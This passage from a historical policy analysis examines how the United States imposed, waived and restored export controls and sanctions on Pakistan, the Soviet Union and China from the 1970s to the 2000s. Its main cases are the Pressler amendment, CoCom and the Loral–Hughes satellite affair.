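4. If he did not certify both points, aid and military sales had to stop, without any vote in Congress.

The amendment's immediate effect was to keep aid moving, even though it looks like a tightening. A Pakistani nuclear historian writes in Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* (2017) that Washington presented it to Pakistan as the only way to continue the aid package, indicated that the certifications would continue for as long as the package lasted, and obtained Pakistan's consent. The wording left Pakistan plenty of room to continue its nuclear work, since a country can enrich uranium, buy components and design a weapon before it possesses a device.

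Reagan certified every year from 1985 to 1988, and his hardest decision came in 1987. That July, American customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani national who had tried to bribe an official for a licence to export a high-strength steel used in centrifuges. He also wanted beryllium, which is used in nuclear weapons. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) show how the government split. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to cut off aid under the Solarz Amendment. The State Department feared that this would weaken Reagan in talks with Moscow over Afghanistan.

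That August, Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia that, according to American information, Pakistan had enriched uranium above 90 per cent. Zia had promised Reagan not to enrich beyond 5 per cent. He laughed off the charge and said the United States would have to take his word.

On 17 December a jury convicted Pervez, and on the same day Reagan certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. He argued that aid was the best way to dissuade Pakistan from acquiring one. Less than two weeks later the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the smuggling network could not exist without "government approval, protection, and funding". In January 1988 Reagan accepted that the Solarz Amendment applied, then waived it. The previous July a congressman had complained that the amendment put the administration so much on the spot that a waiver was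 "virtually inevitable".

Whether Reagan certified something false is harder to settle. The Los Angeles Times (1992) described the continued aid as an apparent violation of the law, based on a June 1983 memo that reported "unambiguous evidence" of a weapons programme, but evidence of a programme doesn't show that Pakistan had a device. The 90 per cent figure is stronger evidence because it shows that Pakistan had the ingredient that is hardest to make, but it doesn't establish that Pakistan had built a weapon either.

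The Symington waiver also expired during this dispute, on 30 September 1987, which automatically restored the original rule and halted aid. On 22 December Congress extended the waiver to April 1990, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan and an embarrassing smuggling case was in the newspapers.

### The cut-off of October 1990

The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. President George H. W. Bush still certified Pakistan that October. A year later he did not, and the Pressler Amendment took effect.

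The cut-off froze $570 million in military aid, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), and stopped arms sales between the two governments. It also ended most economic aid, because the amendment originally covered all assistance. The administration still let private American companies sell arms to Pakistan.

The sanctions are best known for blocking the delivery of F-16s that Pakistan had ordered. Under the contracts, Pakistan owed the American government storage costs for goods it had bought but could not collect. When Congress later allowed the delivery of other military equipment that Pakistan had ordered before October 1990, it expressly excluded the F-16s.

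### Easing, a nuclear test and the return of the waiver

Congress began to loosen the Pressler Amendment with an act that became law on 12 February 1996, though Dianne Rennack's *India and Pakistan* (2002), a review of American sanctions written for Congress, dates the change to 1995. The act confined the ban to military aid and sales, with exceptions for military training, peacekeeping and the fight against drugs and terrorism. It also let the president drop the storage charges.

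India exploded nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. Both countries' tests fell under the Glenn Amendment, which no president had invoked before. It required Bill Clinton to end aid and arms sales, deny government credit, oppose loans from international lenders and stop American banks from lending to either government. He could have delayed the sanctions for up to 30 days but chose not to. The law had no procedure for ending the sanctions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* points out, so only Congress could lift them.

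Congress began easing the sanctions within weeks, for reasons that had little to do with strategy. Pakistan was about to buy 365,000 tonnes of wheat, and the sanctions barred the credit guarantees that American growers relied on. Clinton signed an exemption for farm credit on 14 July 1998, a day before bidding closed. In October Congress let him waive many of the other economic sanctions for a year. In October 1999 it gave him permanent authority to waive all of them, including the Pressler Amendment. To waive the military restrictions, he had to certify that keeping them would not serve national security. He used the new authority more generously for India than for Pakistan, where the army seized power that month.

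After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban government in neighbouring Afghanistan. On 22 September George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on Pakistan, and also those on India so that the two countries were treated equally. The waiver covered the Symington, Glenn and Pressler amendments. Bush could act within 11 days because Congress had created the power to waive these sanctions two years earlier, for other reasons.

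Pakistan still could not receive most aid, because American law also barred aid to governments that had taken power in a coup or fallen behind on their debts. Washington rescheduled $379 million of Pakistani debt on 24 September, and in October Congress allowed the president to waive the coup and debt rules through fiscal 2003. Until then, American assistance had consisted mainly of help for refugees, counter-narcotics work and an education programme, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2001). For fiscal 2003, Bush requested $200 million in economic support and $50 million in military financing. Pakistan had received neither type of aid in 2001.

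### Whether the law or the end of the war restored the rule

The United States restored sanctions and stopped aid to Pakistan in 1990. One explanation is that Pakistan no longer met the condition Congress had set in the Pressler Amendment. Another is that the United States no longer needed Pakistan, and the amendment gave it a convenient way to end the arrangement.

The timing mostly favours the second reading. In December 1987 Norman Wulf, then acting head of the arms control agency, warned that without real nuclear restraint from Pakistan the United States would probably be unable to sustain a significant relationship in a "post-Afghanistan environment". His forecast proved accurate. But the Soviet withdrawal does not seem to have been enough by itself, because Bush could have stopped in October 1989 and did not. The need may have faded slowly, since the Moscow-backed Afghan government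 was still fighting American-backed rebels.

The interpretation depends largely on whether Pakistan's programme changed between the last certification and the refusal. Christine Fair notes that most scholars treat Pakistan as a covert nuclear power from 1990, which would mean the president stopped certifying roughly when the statement became untrue. She argues that Pakistan may have had this status since as early as 1979. If she is right, presidents overlooked the facts for years and stopped when doing so no longer served a purpose. The 1990 date is also weaker evidence for the first reading to the extent that scholars chose it because Bush refused to certify that year.

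Two decisions made after the cut-off suggest that the Pressler Amendment was more than a pretext for ending aid. The administration continued to allow commercial arms sales, and on 5 November 1990, about a month after aid stopped, Congress extended for another year the president's power to waive the Symington Amendment for Pakistan. Neither decision fits a government that simply wanted to end its ties with Pakistan. Without the Pressler Amendment, Washington would probably have reduced aid gradually and might have kept some military aid.

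The history of the Symington Amendment suggests the opposite. Congress kept the waiver power in place until 1994, but the last determination listed in the U.S. Code's *Assistance to Pakistan* covered aid only up to 1 April 1991. The Arms Control Association lists the amendment among the sanctions that Bush lifted in 2001, so it had evidently come back into force in between. Presidents apparently stopped using the waiver while it was still available, but they had little reason to use it when the Pressler Amendment was blocking the aid anyway.

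The most plausible account combines the two readings. While the Soviet army was in Afghanistan, the United States never suspended aid for long, despite an expired waiver, a criminal conviction and evidence of weapons-grade uranium. The Pressler Amendment required the president to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and his willingness to do so depended on how much the United States needed Pakistan strategically. When he stopped certifying this after the Soviet withdrawal, the amendment allowed no waiver, so the sanctions returned abruptly and in full.

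The period after 2001 supports the view that the law mattered. The 1999 waiver power had no time limit and required no yearly statement about Pakistan's weapons. Congress's conditions on military aid for fiscal 2008 concerned the Taliban and other militants. On nuclear smuggling, Congress declared only that a country with a procurement network could not be considered an American ally. Washington suspended military aid again in the 2010s, but over Pakistan's alleged support for militants in Afghanistan. By then, however, Pakistan had been an open nuclear power for years, so a ban meant to keep it from getting the bomb had lost its original purpose.

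### What the sanctions came too late to prevent

The best chance for sanctions to work had probably passed by the first cut-off. At the March 1979 meeting that Rathjens recorded, an official named Despres estimated that Pakistan already had all the equipment for its first 1,000 centrifuges and probably enough for the next 3,000. He thought tighter export controls would delay a larger plant by a year at most. Other officials hoped for a longer delay, but the group was sceptical that any measure would succeed.

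By 1990 Pakistan had the enrichment plant, trained staff and, if American intelligence was correct, several years' experience of making weapons-grade uranium. Halting aid could not undo this. It could stop the delivery of more aircraft, but Pakistan could still use the ones it had. In January 1992 the director of the CIA acknowledged reports that Pakistan was trying to equip its American-supplied F-16s to carry nuclear weapons. Pakistan turned to other suppliers for missiles, buying short-range ones from China and medium-range ones from North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). China also sold it nuclear reactors.

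Pakistan did not test a nuclear weapon while it received the aid, but it also held back for almost eight years after the cut-off and tested only after India had. The lack of tests is therefore weak evidence that the aid bought restraint. Pakistan had also promised to limit enrichment to 5 per cent, which was the promise American officials could check most directly. According to their own information, Pakistan broke it while still receiving the aid.

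## Cold War technology sales to the Soviet Union and China

Washington could waive or restore its sanctions on Pakistan without other countries' help, but its controls on technology for communist countries worked only if other suppliers kept similar ones. The United States relaxed these controls first for the Soviet Union, to improve relations, and then for China, to strengthen it against the Soviet Union. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington reimposed most of the controls it had relaxed for Moscow and kept them in place for nine years. After the Tiananmen killings of June 1989, it cut off arms to China but let most of the trade in civilian technology continue.

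### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in January 1950 and came to include Japan and most of NATO. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), a study by a research office of the US Congress, CoCom was not based on a treaty and probably had no written agreement. Its members undertook to follow rules they had adopted unanimously. At first, American aid gave them a reason to do so. In 1949 the US gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe.

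The members kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and equipment, and one for "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Most arguments concerned the dual-use list, which had three levels:

- Members agreed not to sell goods on List I unless the whole committee approved an exception.
- They could sell goods on List II up to a set quantity.
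- They could sell goods on List III freely, but had to watch how the buyer used them and report the sale.

A government that wanted to sell a List I item took its request to the committee's weekly meeting in Paris, where any member could block the sale by objecting. In 1977 the committee turned down 31 of the 1,087 requests it considered, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. The United States was also the slowest member to reply, because several of its departments had to agree on each answer.

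The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up most of it. US companies accounted for nearly half of the exceptions approved between 1971 and 1978, although the United States had a reputation as the strictest member. One reason was that US companies led the world in computers.

CoCom could not punish a member that broke the rules. A government could also declare that its national interest required a sale, though members did this only about a dozen times in 30 years. More often they did not submit awkward cases to the committee, as Britain did not when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. Switzerland and Sweden stayed outside CoCom and made some of the same goods.

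### Selling to Moscow during détente

Détente, the effort to reduce tension between the superpowers in the 1970s, produced agreements on avoiding accidental war. It made the Soviet Union a calmer rival but not a strategic partner. Washington mainly wanted restraint from Moscow and saw trade as one way to get it.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, reviewed eight disputed exports in *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983). In seven of them, officials had recognised and discussed the military risk before approving the sale.

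President Richard Nixon three times refused to license the sale of 311 gear-cutting machines for Soviet vehicle plants. Officials suggested using the sale to get Soviet help for American prisoners in Vietnam, but the Soviet government publicly rejected any such link. Nixon approved the sale anyway in May 1971, and the documents do not record his reasons.

In 1970, by contrast, officials approved a sale without noticing the danger. They licensed five oil-exploration systems containing a new kind of processor that could also help detect submarines. The US Navy's research laboratory had seen this use almost immediately, but the people reviewing the licence never discussed it.

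Officials sometimes tried to reduce the risk by attaching conditions to sales. In 1975 they let an American company sell a large computer to the Kama River truck plant, on the understanding that company staff would stay at the site for four or five years and report how the plant used the computer. The company objected that the Soviet authorities might accuse its employees of spying. The two sides settled on monthly reports written by a representative of the plant and countersigned by the company. When the GAO later tried to check whether the final licence included all the safeguards, the Commerce Department could not find the document.

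### The Bryant grinders and Soviet missiles

In the most famous sale of the period, the Commerce Department licensed Bryant Chucking Grinder, a Vermont company, in 1972 to sell the Soviet Union precision grinders for making miniature ball bearings. The department had revoked similar licences in 1961. Missile guidance systems rely on gyroscopes to keep track of direction, and imperfect bearings make gyroscopes drift. Critics later blamed the machines for the improved accuracy of Soviet missiles, above all the SS-18, a heavy missile that could threaten American missile silos.

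The licensing history partly supports the critics. Four months before the final approval, the interdepartmental committee unanimously recommended refusing the license. Everyone who reviewed the case knew that the machines would probably ease the Soviet armed forces' shortage of precision bearings. The White House received the recommendation just before Nixon travelled to Moscow but never adopted it.

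After his return, officials reopened the case, arguing that the Soviet Union could buy comparable machines elsewhere. The Commerce Department sent a technician to a Swiss bearing maker, where he watched American and Swiss grinders working side by side and concluded that they were equally good. The Defense Department then withdrew its objection, and the committee reversed its decision with little discussion. Relying on foreign availability contradicted Nixon's stated policy, which ruled out that argument for exports that would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware. The GAO also pointed out that the Defense Department had never asked whether Switzerland could be persuaded not to sell.

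None of this shows that the grinders made Soviet missiles more accurate. The SS-18 was making test flights by 1973, so Soviet engineers must have designed its first guidance system before the American machines could have contributed much. Later versions might have benefited, but accuracy also depends on accelerometers, computers, maps and the behaviour of the warhead as it falls. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987) similarly judged that a handful of laser gyroscopes would probably not change China's missiles dramatically without better mapping.

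The evidence therefore supports the narrower charge that the United States knowingly sold machines that would help the Soviet military obtain bearings, at a time when Nixon wanted better relations. If Swiss companies would have filled the order, an American refusal would have done little more than delay the Soviet Union.

### Closing the Soviet opening after Afghanistan

On 4 January 1980, less than two weeks after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Carter announced that the United States would not sell strategic technology to the Soviet Union, according to a U.S. State Department historical note. He also restricted grain sales and Soviet fishing privileges. His administration suspended existing export licences for the Soviet Union and began to review them.

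At least one of the review's conclusions relied little on new evidence. In 1978 officials had licensed an American company to sell the Soviet Union technology for making and applying protective engine coatings. The Defense Department had at first objected that the methods hardly differed from those used for military jet engines, then accepted a compromise that nobody could enforce. The invasion changed how much risk officials would accept, and in January 1980 the department asked for the licences to be revoked. According to the GAO, the government revoked them using essentially the same information it had used to approve them.

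By then the company had handed over all the technical data and completed part of the training. Most of the production equipment had not left the United States, so the government could still block its export. The government also revoked licences for two industrial lasers in June 1980, after one had gone to a Soviet car plant.

Allied governments joined in, at least at first. In March 1980 a British minister told Parliament that Britain and other countries were studying how to apply CoCom's rules more tightly, and that Britain would submit no new applications during the review (Hansard (1980)). Washington then adopted a "no exceptions" policy and vetoed every request to sell the Soviet Union the most tightly controlled goods.

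Ronald Reagan kept and expanded the policy. By July 1982, his administration had proposed stronger export controls, more work against industrial espionage and a longer list of militarily critical technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Beyond punishing the invasion, Reagan's officials wanted to slow Soviet military technology whatever Moscow did in Afghanistan.

That difference mattered when the Soviet army began to leave Afghanistan. In 1988 Britain and other NATO governments asked Washington to relax the "no exceptions" policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Sanctions Against the Soviets May Be the Hottest Potato on Bush's Plate* reported in February 1989 that the State Department argued the policy punished the occupation and should end with it. The department added that the policy had never covered Poland, whose intelligence and military services worked closely with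 those of the Soviet Union. The Pentagon wanted to keep the policy for national security reasons even after the withdrawal. President George H. W. Bush dropped it in May 1989, about three months after the last Soviet troops had left.

### China as a counterweight to Moscow

China had once faced stricter controls than the Soviet Union. During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a separate committee for trade with China and North Korea, and kept the tougher rules until 1957. By 1979 the same controls applied to China and the Soviet Union.

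The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan then pushed American policy towards the Soviet Union and China in opposite directions. In January 1980, Carter stopped technology sales to Moscow. That same month, his defence secretary, Harold Brown, visited Beijing, and the administration said it would consider selling China non-lethal military equipment. The Reagan administration went much further with China.

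| Year | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | The United States adopted a "two times" rule | Officials looked favourably on civilian goods up to twice the technical level allowed for the Soviet Union |
| 1981 | Washington took China off the list of countries barred from buying American arms | Officials could license weapons case by case |
| 1983 | The Commerce Department moved China to country group V | China joined a licensing category that included Britain, France and India, though security controls still applied |
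| 1984 | China became eligible for the Foreign Military Sales programme | The Pentagon could sell it arms directly |
| 1985 | CoCom created faster approvals for China | Each member could license many more goods without asking the others |

The last step created a "green zone" of goods below a set technical level, which a government could approve on its own. In the United States, the Commerce Department could usually do so in a few weeks, without consulting the Pentagon. Goods above that level still needed a full review, which took more than 200 days on average in December 1986.

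This line was difficult to draw for spectrum analysers, which break a signal into its component frequencies. Factories use them to find faults in machinery, and navies use them to identify submarines from the noise they make. An analyser fell into the green zone if it took at least 50 milliseconds to calculate 512 lines of a signal, though officials approved some that needed only 4 milliseconds. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a moderately looser limit would pose no danger to American submarines, but noted that Taiwan had several older submarines that might be easier to find.

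Trade with China grew quickly. The value of approved American licences, mostly for computers, rose from $374 million in 1980 to about $5.5 billion in 1985. These figures exaggerate what China received. The 1985 licences were worth more than all American exports to China that year, partly because several companies would seek a licence for the same sale.

Arms sales were much smaller, though politically more significant. China bought 24 Sikorsky helicopters, a civilian version of the Black Hawk, and five General Electric turbine engines for its navy. It also paid about $22 million for technology to make artillery shells. The largest project was a $501 million contract to give China's F-8 fighters modern radar and navigation equipment, with deliveries due to start in 1991. In 1985 American companies delivered only about $3 million of arms to China, compared with $100 million to Taiwan.

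American officials justified the sales to China by saying that better air defences and anti-tank weapons would help it deter a Soviet attack without threatening its non-communist neighbours. They tried to hold back technology for nuclear weapons, anti-submarine warfare, electronic warfare, intelligence gathering and sending forces abroad. The two governments had other common interests, which reportedly included gathering sensitive intelligence.

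The strategic case for selling technology to China was strongest at the beginning of the 1980s. From 1982 China described its foreign policy as independent of both superpowers, and in 1985 it signed an agreement with Moscow for $14 billion of trade over five years. CoCom approved its largest relaxation for China later that year. By then officials had other reasons to help China, including exports and the hope that trade would strengthen leaders who favoured economic reform.

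The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1987 that the policy carried "only moderate direct risk" to the United States, because China found advanced technology hard to absorb. For example, British companies had given a Chinese military factory the technology for the Spey jet engine, but the factory never made it successfully. The office expected the risk to grow as Chinese engineers improved.

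### What the Tiananmen sanctions stopped

On the night of 3 June 1989 the Chinese army began killing protesters and bystanders in Beijing as it cleared the streets around Tiananmen Square. On 5 June Bush suspended government arms sales to China, commercial weapons exports and visits between military leaders. The suspension halted the F-8 programme. Later that month he suspended high-level contacts and tried to delay new loans to China from international lenders, and the European Community imposed its own arms embargo.

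Congress wanted sanctions that Bush could not drop quietly. It put them in the Foreign Relations Authorization Act for fiscal 1990 and 1991, which he signed in February 1990. The act suspended:

- licences for weapons and other items on the US munitions list;
- licences for crime-control equipment, such as police gear;
- exports of American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets;
- the start of nuclear trade under a 1985 agreement;
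- new support from two government agencies that promoted American investment and trade.

The act also told the president to seek a halt to further loosening of CoCom's rules for China. He could end each suspension by reporting to Congress either that China had made progress on political reform or that ending the suspension was in the national interest. The second ground let him act regardless of China's conduct, but he had to do so openly, and the sanctions stayed in force if he did nothing.

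Congress did not require Bush to undo the previous decade's relaxations of export controls. China stayed in country group V and kept its green zone, so companies could still sell it many computers, instruments and industrial machines under the 1985 rules. Bush also allowed sales that the new sanctions would otherwise have blocked. In July 1989, for example, he let Boeing deliver airliners to China although their navigation systems were on the munitions list.

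The reversal was therefore nearly complete for weapons but minimal for civilian technology. China cancelled the F-8 upgrade in 1990. In December 1992 Bush released some military equipment that China had already bought, to close the old contracts, but he did not reopen arms sales. The bans on weapons and police equipment have lasted more than three decades.

### Why Washington restored more controls on Moscow than on Beijing

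The loss of the strategic motive explains the Soviet case fairly well. Nixon and his successors had used trade to encourage Soviet restraint, and the invasion of Afghanistan discredited that policy. In China's case, the motive was already fading before Tiananmen. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, and Mikhail Gorbachev visited Beijing in May 1989 to restore normal relations. If losing the motive were enough to bring back a rule, Washington should have restored many of its controls on civilian technology. However, Bush still thought the relationship with China worth protecting, and he secretly sent his national security adviser to Beijing within weeks of the killings. A partial loss of the motive could have led to a partial reversal.

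The two shocks also gave Americans reasons for different restrictions. The invasion of Afghanistan made the Soviet Union look more dangerous abroad, which was a reason to withhold anything that could strengthen its armed forces. The Tiananmen killings showed that the Chinese government was willing to kill its own people, and Americans responded by cutting off sales to the army and the police. The killings gave no new information about whether a Chinese factory could turn a civilian computer to military use, but public anger over them got a ban on arms sales into law when the president wanted to keep his discretion.

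Commercial interests help explain why civilian trade with China survived. In 1977, all of CoCom's exceptions for communist countries were worth $214 million. By 1985, the United States alone was exporting about $3.9 billion of goods to China, and between a quarter and a third of that came from the high-technology industries that export controls affected most. American companies had signed long-term contracts and built joint ventures there. They also faced competition from Japan, which exported twice as much to China as the United States did.

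American policy towards the Soviet Union provides a better test, because Carter restricted both grain and technology sales in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Reagan lifted the grain embargo in April 1981 under pressure from farmers, while the "no exceptions" policy on technology stayed in force until 1989. Grain had less military value than advanced technology, so lobbying was not the only difference. But Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan when the grain embargo ended, and the restriction that hurt a large American industry was lifted eight years before the other.

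CoCom's consensus rule made it much easier to restore controls on Moscow. Détente had relaxed them mainly through individual exceptions, each of which needed every member's approval, so after the invasion of Afghanistan, Washington could block new exceptions alone. *The East-West Trade Policies of America's CoCom Allies* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) explained that European governments had more at stake in trade with the East. Those governments complained about the policy for years, but they could not approve a sale under CoCom's rules over an American veto.

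America's allies cooperated less when Washington had no veto. In 1982 Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and he gave up within months.

CoCom had rewritten its rules for China, so shrinking the green zone would have required the consent of every member, including those that wanted more trade. In 1979 West German officials had warned that favouring China over the Soviet Union might destroy CoCom, and French officials thought it would make a mockery of the committee's purpose. The committee survived, but its members had little reason to give up the new trade later. In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment considered the option of removing China from CoCom review altogether. It warned that if China later moved closer to the Soviet Union, it could be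 difficult to persuade the other members to restore the review.

The allies' reluctance cannot explain the whole difference, because Washington never seriously tested it. The United States could have moved China out of country group V on its own, and it could have used its control over re-exports of American technology to pressure other suppliers. Bush and Congress did neither, most likely because they wanted to punish the Chinese army without losing a growing market to Japan and Europe. The consensus rule would have made a broader reversal less effective if they had attempted one.

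The collapse of the Soviet Union then removed the main reason for CoCom. CoCom disbanded on 31 March 1994, though its members kept many of its restrictions until the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced them in 1996, according to GlyphSignal's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*. Under the new arrangement, each government decides its own exports, so an American president who wants to restore a control on China today cannot veto sales by Japan or the Netherlands and must persuade each supplier separately.

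## American satellites on Chinese rockets, 1988 to 2013

The sanctions that followed the Tiananmen killings barred American companies from launching satellites on Chinese rockets unless the president granted a waiver. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton granted 13 waivers in less than nine years, and Clinton moved commercial satellites to a more lenient licensing system. After American engineers helped China explain a rocket crash, Congress passed a law that undid Clinton's change. The law covered exports to allies as well as China, and Congress did not loosen it for 14 years.

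### Cheap launches and frequent waivers

A company that launches a satellite abroad has to export it first. Its engineers must also exchange technical data with the people who attach the satellite to the rocket.

Ronald Reagan's administration told Congress in September 1988 that it would license the first three launches of American satellites from China, according to *China*, a Congressional Research Service chronology updated in October 2003. Washington still saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and American satellite makers needed rockets. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) explains that the US government had planned to launch nearly all satellites on the space shuttle, so companies had begun winding down production of ordinary rockets. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the United States had too few launchers. An American launch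 came to cost two to four times as much as a Russian or Chinese one.

In December 1988 China signed an agreement to safeguard American technology at its launch sites. A month later it promised to charge prices "on a par" with those of Western competitors, and the United States agreed to let it launch nine American satellites by the end of 1994.

Bush issued the first waiver in December 1989, six months after the Tiananmen Square killings. He granted three in all, and Clinton granted ten, seven of them in 1996. The early waivers mostly covered satellites for customers outside mainland China, such as an Australian operator, but later ones increasingly covered satellites for China's own use.

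Clinton also relaxed a separate set of sanctions by reinterpreting them. In August 1993 he penalised 11 Chinese defence organisations for sending missile equipment to Pakistan. The State Department argued that the penalties blocked all satellite exports, while the Commerce Department argued that they blocked none. Hughes and Martin Marietta, two large satellite makers, lobbied against a ban. In January 1994 the administration announced that the penalties did not apply to commercial communications satellites.

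### Moving satellites to the Commerce Department

The State Department licenses exports of weapons and other items on the US munitions list. It bases its decisions on national security and foreign policy, and it must notify Congress of large sales. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods, usually with fewer restrictions.

Bush moved export control of the less sensitive communications satellites to the Commerce Department in October 1992. In October 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided to keep control of the rest at the State Department, but Clinton overruled him on 12 March 1996. That week China was firing missiles into the sea near Taiwan's ports, and the United States had just sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area.

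Clinton therefore relaxed the rule when relations with China were very poor. Later, in October 1997, he and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, announced that their countries would build towards a "constructive strategic partnership", and Jiang then toured a Hughes satellite plant in Los Angeles. By that time presidents had granted 12 of the 13 waivers. The shortage of American rockets and the companies' lobbying explain most of the relaxation better than a wish for China's help does.

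A White House memo from March 1998, published by the Washington Times, came closer to a strategic bargain. It proposed a blanket waiver for satellites and a larger launch quota if China did more to stop the spread of missiles. Clinton's policy of partnership with China may explain why he wanted to relax the rules further.

The State and Commerce Departments both licensed launches, but the Defense Department sent monitors only to those licensed by State. As a result, nobody from the government watched three Commerce-licensed launches of Hughes satellites in 1995 and 1996. The administration began requiring monitors for Commerce licences in late 1996.

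### What the engineers told China

On 15 February 1996 a Long March 3B rocket exploded soon after lift-off and hit a village. It was carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. China reported six deaths, though the true number was probably higher.

The insurers of the next launch wanted outside experts to check China's explanation. China set up a review committee with members from Loral, Hughes and European companies, and asked Wah Lim, a Loral engineer, to chair it. The committee met in California and then in Beijing, with no American official present. It influenced the Chinese investigation as follows:

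1. Chinese engineers blamed the inner part of the rocket's inertial measurement unit, which senses the rocket's movements so that it can steer.
2. The committee compared this explanation with the data the rocket had transmitted in flight and found that they did not fully agree.
3. Its preliminary report suggested other causes, including a fault in the "follow-up frame", another part of the same unit. A Loral employee faxed the report to China in May 1996 without the State Department's approval.
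4. About ten days later Chinese engineers began to investigate the follow-up frame. In October they confirmed that it had failed.

A Chinese rebuttal published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999) claims that Chinese scientists found the fault independently. The Defense Department thought the committee had very likely led them to it, according to the US House Select Committee that investigated the affair. A review by several US agencies concluded only that the report may have helped China find the cause sooner. The timing suggests that the report helped, but Chinese engineers might eventually have noticed the same mismatch in their data.

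Hughes had given more direct advice a year earlier. In January 1995 a rocket carrying its Apstar-2 satellite exploded, and Hughes concluded that high winds had crushed the fairing, the nose cone that protects a satellite during launch. The Defense Department later found that Hughes had shown Chinese engineers "serious flaws" in how they calculated the forces on the fairing. One Commerce Department official had cleared the company's report for release to China without consulting the Defense or State departments.

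### Whether the advice helped Chinese missiles

China developed its first Long March rockets from ballistic missiles, and the same organisations build both. The CIA compared the technology in satellite launchers and long-range missiles and found that 6 of 11 categories were the same, including engines and propellants. Four more were similar, including guidance, and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

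The agencies that reviewed the Loral case worried that Chinese engineers had seen "Western diagnostic processes", the methods experienced companies use to trace a failure and prevent another. Engineers can apply those methods to any rocket or missile. The agencies were less worried about China learning why one guidance unit had failed, which would not necessarily help it build a different one.

In June 1998 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 10 to create the select committee, known as the Cox Committee after its Republican chairman, Christopher Cox. In its declassified report of May 1999, the committee found that Loral and Hughes had "deliberately acted without the legally required license". It said their advice had made Chinese rockets more reliable and would be useful for future missiles. It judged that China could adapt the Long March guidance system for a planned missile that would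 travel by road. But it rejected an allegation that Motorola, another American company, had shown China how to design a device for releasing several satellites from one rocket. Critics feared China could use such a device to release several warheads.

Johnston and colleagues criticised the committee mainly for assuming the worst and treating chances to steal or misuse technology as signs that China had done so. For example, the committee found no witness who could confirm that controlled technology had leaked at a launch site, but insisted that this did not rule out a leak. Lewis Franklin, the retired missile intelligence specialist who wrote their chapter on rockets, thought a road-mobile missile would put much harsher forces on its guidance system than a Long March does, and doubted that China would need a large satellite fairing on a missile. But he accepted that the American example of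 rigorous fault analysis might help China with later missiles. Johnston and colleagues also acknowledged that some of the committee's evidence might still be classified.

Spratt, a Democrat who had served on the Cox committee, accepts in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the unlicensed investigations transferred technology to China. But he says a rumour that the crash had compromised American encryption equipment was unfounded. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that American technology had entered China's existing long-range missiles, and thought help from other countries was probably more important. It still concluded that the information would let China improve its missiles.

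There is therefore good evidence that the companies gave China useful engineering advice without the required permission, but much weaker evidence on how much this improved Chinese missiles. Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002 without admitting the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003 and acknowledged that the offences were serious.

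### How Congress took the decision from the president

The New York Times reported in April 1998 that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. Two months earlier, Clinton had granted Loral a waiver for another satellite, although the department had warned that doing so could harm any prosecution. Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced the waiver, but the donations made the affair more damaging for Clinton.

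In May the House voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China as part of its defence bill. The Senate's bill had no such ban. Negotiators dropped the ban but kept another House provision, which returned all commercial satellites to the munitions list. Johnston and colleagues object that no committee held hearings on the provision itself, although several had held hearings on satellite exports to China that summer.

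Clinton "strongly opposed" returning satellite export licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department, but on 17 October 1998 he signed the defence act that required it. The White House then reportedly drafted an order to preserve a role for Commerce, and the chairmen of six congressional committees warned Clinton not to defy the law. The State Department regained control on 15 March 1999.

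The act also required a licence for any investigation of a failed launch and made companies pay for government monitors. The president could still waive the Tiananmen sanctions, but he had to give Congress a detailed justification each time. CRS recorded no further waivers up to October 2003. China made four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none in the next three years. George W. Bush's administration also contributed to the decline in September 2001, when it imposed new sanctions over missile exports to Pakistan that blocked satellite sales to China.

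Congress restored the rule while Clinton still wanted China's cooperation, even though a large industry objected and European companies could sell similar satellites. The scandal gave Congress a reason to act, and it enacted the measure over Clinton's objections by including it in the annual defence act.

### What the rule cost American companies

The munitions list restricted foreign companies as well as American ones. If a European company put a single controlled American part in a satellite, it needed Washington's permission to send the satellite to another country. Under Commerce rules, it could usually re-export a satellite without permission when American parts made up less than 25 per cent of the value.

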